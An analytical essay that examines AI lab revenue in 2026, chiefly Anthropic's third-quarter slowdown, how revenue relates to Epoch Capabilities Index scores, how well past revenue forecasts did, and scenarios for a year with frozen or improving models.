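If models stopped improving at every lab, no lab could gain customers by releasing a better one. Each lab's growth would depend on its products, sales and prices, while the market would keep growing through adoption. The benefit one lab gets from having a better model than its rivals is therefore weak evidence of how fast the industry would grow without new capabilities.

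### Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when it released three major models. If growth had stayed at 144%, third-quarter revenue would have been about $28.2 billion, $11.3 billion more than it was. Observers have offered several explanations, but most of the factors they cite were too small or came at the wrong time to account for that gap.

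The slowdown began before the start of the quarter. The table shows the run rates, with the May figure placed mid-month because Anthropic said only that its run rate had crossed $47 billion "earlier this month".

| Period in 2026 | Run rate | Growth a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 6 April | $9B to $30B | 46% |
| 6 April to mid-May | $30B to $47B | about 40% |
| Mid-May to the end of July | $47B to $65B | about 14% |
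| August and September | $65B to $71B | 4.5% |
| October | $71B to $81B | 14% |

Growth had already dropped to about a third of its earlier pace by June or July, so anything that started in August or September, such as the release of GPT-6 Astra, can explain only the later drop.

Price cuts explain about 5% of the $11.3 billion gap. Holidays are a slightly more plausible explanation, since Ehsan reports that Anthropic warns of swings in holiday usage. But summer holidays would have had to cut the quarter's potential revenue by 40% to explain the whole gap. Anthropic's revenue also grew 70% to 80% in the third quarter of 2025, faster than in the following quarter, so there was no visible summer dip that year.

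Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic withdrew both models until the department lifted the controls weeks later, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic Launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 AI Models*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Touts 14-Fold Jump in Revenue for Would-Be Investors* relays a Financial Times report that the ban helped slow revenue growth in June, and that investors said business later recovered. This is close to an experiment in taking away a lab's best models, and revenue growth seems to have slowed as a result. But it can't explain much of the third quarter's weak growth, because a poor June lowers the second-quarter total and so makes growth in the next quarter look better.

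#### Models that users disliked

Mowshowitz mainly blames Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, which users disliked. Anthropic said at release that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. Fortune (2026) linked this to complaints about sloppy code from Claude Code.

The timing fits less well. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, and its run rate rose by more than half in the following weeks. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's best-selling model among Ramp's customers in July. Customers may have bought these models because they were the best Claude models available, while giving some of their work to other labs. That shift would show up only gradually.

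#### Stronger rivals

OpenAI's results support the idea that Anthropic lost ground to a rival. According to press reports, OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third. The two labs' combined revenue rose 48%, from $18.3 billion to $27 billion.

OpenAI's first-quarter revenue isn't public, but it was probably between $5 billion (a quarter of its run rate at the end of 2025) and $6.7 billion (its second-quarter revenue). If so, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew by 60% to 88% in the second quarter and by 48% in the third, a much milder slowdown than Anthropic's alone. Growth in dollars didn't slow. The two labs added about $8.7 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion to $8.5 billion in the second.

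So a good part of Anthropic's slowdown came from growth going to OpenAI instead. HeadTopics also mentions competition from cheaper models, many of them Chinese. Sales of these models are too small to have taken billions of dollars a quarter directly, but the competition could have led customers to ask Anthropic for discounts.

#### Saturation among programmers

Saturation is the explanation that matters most for the larger dispute, and Understanding AI leaves it open as a possibility. A saturated coding market should have slowed OpenAI too, since it also sells coding agents, yet OpenAI's growth sped up. However, OpenAI also earns revenue from consumer subscriptions and advertising, which could have hidden weakness in coding. The two labs' percentage growth did fall, but that also happens in the middle of an S-curve, well before the market is full.

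Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October, the first full month after the release of Opus 5.5. That was about as fast as in June and July and far slower than in the spring. The increase suggests that customers still had more to buy, but it doesn't show a new growth curve like the one that began after Opus 4.5. OpenAI's run rate barely moved in October or November, so some of Anthropic's gain was probably spending that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

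Part of the October rise may also have come from something other than new abilities. Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task, and Anthropic may have had more computing capacity to sell after a long shortage. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and any jump in revenue that follows will be just as hard to interpret, because it could come from efficiency rather than capability. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes the models' selling points as cost and speed, and HeadTopics gives Anthropic's figures of up to 30% faster and 20% cheaper.

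### Revenue and benchmark scores

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, reports in its 2026 forecast update that revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point increase in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI is Epoch AI's measure of model capability, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

The group fitted an exponential curve to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, whichever company that was at the time. With the frontier at about 161 points, the relation is

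revenue = R × 10^((ECI − 161) / 15)

where R is the leading developer's current revenue. Each additional point raises revenue by about 17%. The group uses the curve to estimate when AI will reach a level it calls Automated Coder, at which a leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It guesses how much revenue a company would have by then and reads off the ECI score that the curve gives for it. Of its three methods for dating Automated Coder, it trusts revenue less than its preferred one, which measures how much AI speeds up programmers.

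The group acknowledges that its curve ignores other influences on revenue, such as how much of its compute a lab uses to serve customers and how much profit it makes on them, and that even if those stayed fixed, revenue might not grow exponentially with ECI. The group also expects revenue growth to slow, and uses 5x to 7x a year as its current estimate instead of the 10x that Anthropic had sustained for several years. With the frontier advancing 15 ECI points a year, that amounts to assuming that a tenfold rise in revenue will take 18 to 21 points from now on.

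The number of points per tenfold rise in revenue depends heavily on whose revenue is counted. The frontier rose about 18 points, from 142.7 to 161, between OpenAI's December 2024 model o1 and the AI Futures Project's update.

| Whose revenue | End of 2024 | August 2026 | Multiple | ECI points per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $1B | $65B | 65x | 10 |
| Both labs combined | $6.5B | $105B | 16x | 15 |
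| Leading developer (OpenAI, then Anthropic) | $6B | $65B | 11x | 18 |
| OpenAI | $6B | over $40B | 6.7x | 22 |

The frontier score was the same for every lab, so Anthropic's steeper slope reflects its growing market share. Only the combined figure comes close to measuring how the market responds to better models, and it happens to match the group's 15 points.

#### Two rising lines

Revenue and ECI would match closely even if neither affected the other. Suppose ECI rises by 15 points every year and revenue multiplies by 10 every year. After t years the score is 161 + 15t and revenue is R × 10^t. Eliminating t gives the formula above, without assuming that either causes the other. World population grows by roughly 70 million a year, so it would be equally accurate to say that revenue has risen tenfold for every 70 million people added.

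Economists usually compare changes in growth rates instead of levels. If capability drives revenue, revenue growth should speed up when growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) speeds up, and slow down when it slows. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models, which made up the whole frontier before then, advanced at 6 points a year.

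If revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points, those speeds imply revenue growth of 2.5x a year before the change and 8.6x after it. Growth in the two labs' combined revenue did speed up, from 3.1x in 2024 to 4.7x in 2025, which is some evidence for the relation, though the increase was much smaller than predicted. But OpenAI's revenue had grown more than tenfold in 2023, when the frontier was advancing slowly.

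Since then, frontier ECI scores have kept rising at the same steady rate, while revenue growth has varied widely. The combined run rate grew at an annualised 7.5x in the first eight months of 2026 and at about 2.5x from August to October. A steady rise in ECI can't explain both the surge and the slowdown. Thresholds could, if the models became reliable enough for long coding tasks at some point during that rise, but then investors couldn't predict the timing of the next surge from ECI alone.

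Revenue may also drive capability. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. Revenue and capability would then rise together even if most of the revenue came from adoption of older models. Finding out which drives the other would require a period when the best models stopped improving while the labs kept selling, and there has been none in the two years since September 2024.

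## Forecasts of lab revenue and what each assumes

OpenAI, Anthropic, their bankers and outside researchers have all forecast lab revenue. Nearly all of them expected models to keep improving, so the accuracy of their forecasts shows how well people can predict revenue while models improve, but doesn't directly test what would happen if models stopped improving. Some also explain what they think growth depends on.

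Some forecasts of lab revenue extend a recent growth trend, others compare the labs with earlier companies, and the rest estimate how many customers will buy each product and at what price.

### Extending a growth trend

If revenue is now R and has been multiplying by g each year, the forecast for t years from now is

R × g^t

The difficulty is choosing g. For OpenAI, Epoch AI used a statistical test to pick the date when growth changed, accepting a break in the trend only if it improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. It then refitted the line to 5,000 random resamples of the data, which gave a growth range of 3.0x to 3.4x a year since the end of 2023.

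That trend held for about another year. OpenAI's run rate was $13 billion in August 2025, so the range implied $39 billion to $44 billion a year later, and the reported figure was just over $40 billion. Growth of 3.4x a year from $20 billion in December 2025 gives $50 billion at the end of September 2026, which is what OpenAI reported. But it gives $61 billion at the end of November, when the run rate was still about $50 billion. The range measures only how precisely Epoch AI could estimate past growth, so it can't be used to predict when growth might change.

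In February 2026 Epoch AI projected Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue by extending their past growth trends. Since passing $1 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic had grown 10x a year and OpenAI 3.4x. If those rates continued, Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026. Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast. It noted that Anthropic had grown only 7x a year since July 2025 and that both companies reportedly expected slower growth in 2026 than the trends implied.

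Anthropic did overtake OpenAI on time, with second-quarter revenue well ahead of OpenAI's even after subtracting the cloud providers' fees. But the trend line was much too low. Growing 10x a year from $9 billion at the start of the year would have brought Anthropic's run rate to about $35 billion by the end of July, and the reported figure was $65 billion.

A forecaster who extrapolated from the spring of 2026 would have made the opposite mistake. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that Anthropic's annualised revenue would reach about $800 billion if its first-quarter growth lasted all year. It calls that projection stupid and expects growth to slow within months. By October, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached about a tenth of that figure.

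The table shows how much the forecast depends on the period used to measure growth. Each row starts from Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion in October 2026 and assumes that the growth rate from one past period continues for a year.

| Period used to measure growth | Growth a year | Run rate in October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | about 80x | $6.5 trillion |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 12.3x | $1.0 trillion |
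| October 2026 | 4.9x | $390B |
| End of July to end of October 2026 | 2.4x | $195B |
| August and September 2026 | 1.7x | $138B |

One-off events can also distort growth rates measured over short periods. In August, Anthropic cut off customers who were violating its policies, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026). OnlyCFO estimated that those customers had been paying about $4 billion a year. If so, Anthropic's run rate at the end of September would have been about $75 billion without the cutoff, and the last row would show growth of 2.4x instead of 1.7x.

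Extrapolating revenue growth over many years can produce implausibly large figures. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a simple extrapolation that reaches $100 trillion in annualised revenue around the end of 2031. Starting from OpenAI's $20 billion at the end of 2025, revenue would have to grow about 4.1x a year for six years to reach that level. The group gave the extrapolation some weight but preferred to forecast AI capabilities, because revenue trends "change all the time".

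The AI Futures Project's August 2026 curve forecasts revenue from ECI scores instead of the date, so a slowdown in data-centre construction would also slow the revenue forecast. The group assumed growth of 5x to 7x a year, which would have taken Anthropic from $65 billion at the end of July to between $97 billion and $106 billion by the end of October. Anthropic reached $81 billion, though three months is a short test. The group also says its forecasts describe what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown wouldn't count against them.

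### Comparing with past companies

In October 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI doubted, based on past companies, that OpenAI's revenue would reach $100 billion in 2028. He said $50 billion that year would itself be impressive. OpenAI's run rate was already close to $50 billion in September 2026.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reached a more optimistic conclusion from the same kind of evidence. Its *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) lists how long companies took to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. Microsoft needed 28 years, Amazon 18, Google 14 and ByteDance six. FutureSearch calculated that this time was falling by roughly 40% a decade, which would let OpenAI reach $100 billion in four years, by 2027.

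OpenAI now expects its revenue to pass $100 billion in 2027, so FutureSearch's cruder comparison may turn out more accurate than Burnham's. But FutureSearch's list includes only companies that reached $100 billion, so it shows how quickly they got there. A forecaster also needs to know how often companies that grow this fast reach that level.

Burnham found four American companies that had gone from less than $1 billion in revenue to more than $10 billion within three years: Google, Uber, Cheniere Energy and the vaccine maker Moderna. Only Google went on to reach $100 billion. The other three have yet to pass $40 billion, and Moderna's revenue spiked because of the pandemic.

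### Building up from customers and prices

FutureSearch's main forecast, from May 2025, put OpenAI's run rate at $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% interval of $11 billion to $70 billion. OpenAI was then at about $8 billion. FutureSearch estimated revenue separately for each kind of product:

- ChatGPT would have 62 million paying consumers.
- Subscriptions for companies would bring in about $9 billion.
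- Developers would pay about $5 billion to use the models in their own software.
- Agents would bring in $3.7 billion, mostly from 1.1 million people paying $200 a month for research assistants.

The median forecast assumed that AI would not yet be replacing software engineers or researchers. To reach $70 billion, OpenAI would need agents that could replace workers in software engineering, research and customer service. In the $11 billion case, competition from Microsoft, departing staff and a shortage of data centres would make revenue peak in 2026 and then fall.

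OpenAI's run rate passed $39 billion in August 2026, about ten months earlier than FutureSearch had forecast, though it is still inside the forecast's interval. FutureSearch had marked the forecast as superseded in June. Because it estimated each product separately, its errors are easier to find. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers by November 2026, far more than the 62 million in the forecast, although the two counts may not cover the same plans. FutureSearch also underestimated how soon companies would pay for coding agents.

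A companion analysis, FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025), examined what it would take for OpenAI to reach about $100 billion in revenue by mid-2027. It found that agents would have to supply two-thirds of the total, with agent revenue rising from $0.5 billion to $62.6 billion in about two years. FutureSearch explicitly assumed that models would keep improving at recent rates, so that agents could reliably do increasingly complex office work.

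OpenAI would have to double its run rate to reach $100 billion by June 2027. Anthropic, which FutureSearch wasn't forecasting, needs to grow by only about a quarter from its October level. Usage charges, which rise as agents do more work, made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A lab may well reach $100 billion by mid-2027, largely through agents as FutureSearch described, but Anthropic is more likely to do so than OpenAI. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic because Anthropic counts its cloud sales gross.

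Forecasters who build up from customers and prices tend to miss products that don't exist yet. They can also reach almost any total by starting from a large enough market. Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?* (2026) reports that the investment bank Needham thinks AI could address a tenth of the $56 trillion global labour market. That $5.6 trillion is more than 40 times the two labs' run rate, but the figure doesn't show how quickly firms would start paying.

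### What the labs projected

OpenAI told investors in early 2025 that it expected more than $125 billion in revenue in 2029, with much of the growth coming from agents and new products. Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, called this forecast "fantasy" because revenue was less than $4 billion in 2024 and would have to more than double every year for five years.

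By the autumn OpenAI was projecting growth of 2.3x in 2026, 2x in 2027 and 1.6x in 2028. From $13 billion in 2025, revenue would reach about $30 billion, $60 billion and just under $100 billion. ChatGPT would bring in half of the 2028 total, and Burnham calculated that this half was equivalent to 210 million Plus subscriptions at 2025 prices. In February 2026 OpenAI projected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, according to a person cited in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026).

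OpenAI has since raised its near-term forecasts and expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. That implies about $35 billion for 2026, a sixth more than OpenAI had projected a year earlier. If the new forecast is right, OpenAI will pass its 2028 target a year early.

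OpenAI's latest short-term forecast looks too high, however. In October the company expected to end 2026 with a run rate of $70 billion, according to Bloomberg, as relayed in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026). Steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September would have brought the run rate to about $63 billion by the end of November, but it was still about $50 billion. To reach the target, it would have to grow 40% in December alone.

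People familiar with OpenAI's sales blamed the shortfall largely on the weak reception of GPT-6.2, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. If they are right, OpenAI was counting on a new model to bring in more spending, which fits the view that growth needs new capabilities. But disappointed users could have moved to Claude, so the shortfall doesn't show that total demand for AI stopped growing.

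The flat autumn makes the forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027 harder to reach. The run rate would have to grow about 3.8x during the year from $50 billion, compared with about 2.2x if it had started at $70 billion.

#### Anthropic's plans

Anthropic has repeatedly underestimated its own growth. In late 2023 it told investors to expect a revenue run rate of $500 million by the end of 2024. Within three months it had raised the forecast to more than $850 million, according to *Anthropic Projects At Least $850 Million in Annualized Revenue Rate Next Year* (Heeter and Palazzolo, 2023). The actual run rate at the end of 2024 was about $1 billion.

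Anthropic's "base case" for 2025 was revenue of about $2 billion, according to Palazzolo and Efrati's *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*, but the company's actual revenue was $4.59 billion. A comment under the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* cites an Anthropic projection of $34.5 billion in revenue for 2027, and the company earned almost that much in the first nine months of 2026.

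In late 2025 Anthropic was aiming for a run rate of $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026, according to a press report copied on Longterm Wiki. Its run rate passed $30 billion in early April. Companies have some reason to give investors targets they can beat, but that alone probably doesn't explain a threefold underestimate. Anthropic had also planned its computing capacity for growth of 10x a year, and still ran short.

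#### Goldman Sachs and other analysts

In November 2026, Goldman Sachs, one of the banks that led Anthropic's stock-market listing, gave a much more optimistic forecast. It expected Anthropic's revenue to reach about $685 billion in 2030, including $586 billion from business customers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). Anthropic itself reportedly forecast $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. The bank's yearly figures come from a Financial Times report relayed by IT之家 in *高盛预计 Anthropic 2030 年营收突破 6000 亿美元，并跻身全球营收最高企业之列* (2026).

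| Year | Goldman's revenue forecast for Anthropic | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $52B | 11.3x |
| 2027 | $136B | 2.6x |
| 2029 | $442B | 1.8x, on average over two years |
| 2030 | about $685B | 1.5x |

So even Goldman, the optimistic bank, expected growth of several hundred percent a year to end with 2026. The reports don't include its assumptions about future models, but Goldman expected Anthropic to spend nearly $400 billion a year on compute by 2030. Its forecasts imply about $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute, less than Anthropic earned per dollar in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's growth in this forecast therefore comes from buying far more compute, without earning more from each dollar of it.

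Goldman stood to earn fees from the listing, so it had an incentive to be optimistic. Its staff described the forecast orally to a potential investor while selling the shares, according to El Balad's *جولدمان ساكس يتوقع قفزة هائلة في إيرادات أنثروبيك إلى 600 مليار دولار* (2026). Before SpaceX went public in June, Goldman had also forecast that the company's AI revenue would grow from $3.2 billion to $322 billion in five years.

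The 2026 figure already looks too low. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months, and at a run rate of $81 billion it would earn about $20 billion in the fourth quarter even without further growth, for a total of about $53 billion for the year.

After the listing, Needham forecast growth of more than 150% in 2027, close to Goldman's 2.6x. Melius, a research firm, is optimistic because it expects customers to use Claude more as each task gets cheaper, which doesn't require new capabilities. Citizens, an investment bank, instead cited Claude's role in building its own successor.

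### How the forecasts have done

| Date and forecaster | Forecast | Method | Assumption about capability | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023, Anthropic | Run rate over $850M at end of 2024 | Company plan | Not reported | About $1B |
| Early 2025, Anthropic | About $2B in 2025 | Company plan | Not reported | $4.59B |
| May 2025, FutureSearch | OpenAI run rate of $39B by mid-2027 ($11B to $70B) | Customers and prices | Better assistants, but no AI software engineers | Passed $39B in August 2026 |
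| Autumn 2025, OpenAI | About $30B in 2026 and $100B in 2028 | Company plan | Agents and new products | About $35B expected for 2026 |
| Late 2025, Anthropic | Run rate of $20B to $26B at end of 2026 | Company plan | Not reported | $81B in October |
| February 2026, Epoch AI | Anthropic passes OpenAI by mid-2026 | Growth trend | Whatever drove past growth continues | Correct |
| February 2026, OpenAI | Over $280B in 2030 | Company plan | Not reported | Too early |
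| August 2026, AI Futures Project | Leading lab grows 5x to 7x a year | Trend linked to ECI | ECI rises 15 points a year | Pace of 2.4x a year to October |
| October 2026, OpenAI | Run rate of $70B at end of 2026 | Company plan | Not reported | $50B at end of November |
| November 2026, Goldman Sachs | Anthropic earns $136B in 2027 and about $685B in 2030 | Not reported | Not reported | Too early |
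| December 2026, OpenAI | $105B in 2027 | Company plan | Not reported | Too early |

Until the summer of 2026, most forecasting errors were underestimates. Forecasts based on comparisons with past companies were the least accurate, Anthropic's own plans were far too low, and forecasts that extended a trend were the most accurate. Since then, the misses in the table have been overestimates, with both OpenAI and the AI Futures Project expecting faster growth than occurred.

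This record is weak evidence that extending trends is the best method, because people study forecasts of OpenAI and Anthropic only after seeing how much they grew. You and Bye note that every other company dedicated to developing models, including Mistral in France and the Chinese labs, had revenue below $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026. A forecaster who extended rapid early growth for all these companies in 2023 would have been right about two of them and badly wrong about others.

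The successes also aren't independent, because the same surge in spending on coding agents pushed revenue past both Anthropic's plans and what precedent suggested, and helped Epoch AI's overtaking forecast come true. A test of the three methods would need many companies, chosen before anyone knew how they would do.

### One more year on frozen models

A worked example for the next year, starting from the two labs' combined run rate of about $131 billion in the autumn of 2026, shows what each side has to believe. In the first case, models stop improving and the share of American firms using AI rises from 22% to 30%, a 36% increase, which is about the recent pace.

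For simplicity, treat all the labs' revenue as if it came from these firms. At constant prices, revenue can grow 4x, to $524 billion, only if average spending per firm rises by

4 / (30 / 22) ≈ 2.9x

Average spending per firm rose by about that much in the eight months to July 2026, but the labs released several better models in that time. In the freeze scenario, firms would have to repeat the increase within a year using the models they already have.

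For a single firm to raise its average bill per Claude user from $75 a month to $220, about one in ten of those users would have to start using AI as heavily as the top 5% of Claude Code users, at about $1,500 a month each. Programmers have done this. For accountants and lawyers to do it with today's models, they would need tools that let them delegate long tasks and check the results quickly.

Existing customers would probably have to increase their spending even more, because most new customers would be smaller firms. If each new customer spent a quarter as much as an existing one, existing customers would have to spend 3.7x as much. If new customers spent as much as everyone else, but a fifth of the labs' revenue came from individual subscribers whose spending stayed flat, average spending per firm would have to rise 3.5x.

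The table shows how much revenue would grow under other assumptions.

| Growth in spending per firm | 26% of firms use AI | 30% | 34% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.6x | 1.9x |
| 1.5x | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.3x |
| 2x | 2.4x | 2.7x | 3.1x |
| 2.9x | 3.5x | 4.0x | 4.5x |

Revenue depends most on spending per firm. Raising adoption from 26% to 34% of firms increases revenue by less than a third, while raising spending per firm from 1.2x to 2.9x more than doubles it.

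When Snowflake went public, its customers were increasing their spending 1.5x a year, which was exceptional for business software. If models were frozen, growth of 1.2x to 2x a year in customers' spending seems reasonable, since AI spending is growing faster than spending on Snowflake was but would no longer be boosted by new releases. With 30% of firms using AI, revenue would then grow 1.6x to 2.7x, to between $215 billion and $360 billion. This is a guess, because nobody has seen customers use frozen models for a year.

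### One more year of better models

If models keep improving, the ECI relation gives a forecast directly:

growth in revenue = 10^(points gained / points per tenfold rise)

The frontier has been gaining about 14 points a year. The number of points needed for a tenfold rise in revenue is much less certain. It has been 15 in the past, and the AI Futures Project's expectation of slower growth implies roughly 20. From August to October 2026, the two labs' combined revenue grew at only 2.5x a year, which implies about 35 points.

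| Points per tenfold rise in revenue | 12 points gained | 14 points | 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.3x | 8.6x | 11.7x |
| 20 | 4.0x | 5.0x | 6.3x |
| 35 | 2.2x | 2.5x | 2.9x |

At 14 points, the combined run rate in the autumn of 2027 could be anywhere from about $330 billion to $1.1 trillion. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about how customers will respond to better models. The plausible range for benchmark progress changes the forecast far less, so revenue would be hard to predict even if we knew exactly how capable the models would be.

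Limited compute makes the top of the range unlikely. To grow revenue 8.6x, Anthropic would have to earn more than twice as much per dollar of committed compute as in the third quarter of 2026, or buy much more capacity at short notice. Growth of 5x would require about 40% more per dollar, which is difficult but closer to what Anthropic has managed before. This narrows the range to 2.5x–5x, or about $330 billion to $655 billion.

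The two ranges overlap at around $340 billion, so a run rate near that level in the autumn of 2027 would fit either strong adoption of existing models or a weak response to better ones. OpenAI's and Goldman's forecasts of 2027 revenue add up to $241 billion, which implies a combined run rate of roughly $310 billion by the autumn. OpenAI and Goldman, a banker to its rival, therefore expect growth that strong adoption could produce by itself, although they also expect better models.

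The forecast from the ECI relation already includes some customers who are catching up with older models, so adding the freeze forecast to it would count them twice.

### The $300 billion test

You and Bye expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually even if progress stops in August 2027, provided that benchmark scores rise quickly until then and the two labs' combined run rate passes $300 billion. They don't give a calculation. The combined run rate was $105 billion in August 2026, so it would have to grow about 2.9x to reach $300 billion. October's total of $131 billion was roughly on that path, but OpenAI's lack of growth in November was a setback.

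The trillion dollars refers to the whole AI industry, so the claim is more modest than it sounds. In August 2026 the generative AI industry was earning nearly twice as much as the two labs. If that ratio held, the industry would be earning about $570 billion a year when the labs reached $300 billion, and would have to grow only 1.75x to reach $1 trillion.

Adoption could plausibly provide that. Suppose customers would never spend more than $1 trillion on the models of August 2027, and that an industry like this takes five years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual revenue. If revenue follows a logistic curve, it would rise by about a third in the first year of the freeze and reach $950 billion after three years.

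The judgement could still be wrong if customers were overspending when progress stopped. Most companies in McKinsey's survey said AI had not affected their operating profit, and firms may be buying it partly because they expect the next model to make it profitable. If they stopped expecting that, some would cut back. Even if You and Bye are right, an industry that takes three years to grow from $570 billion to $950 billion is growing by less than 20% a year on average.
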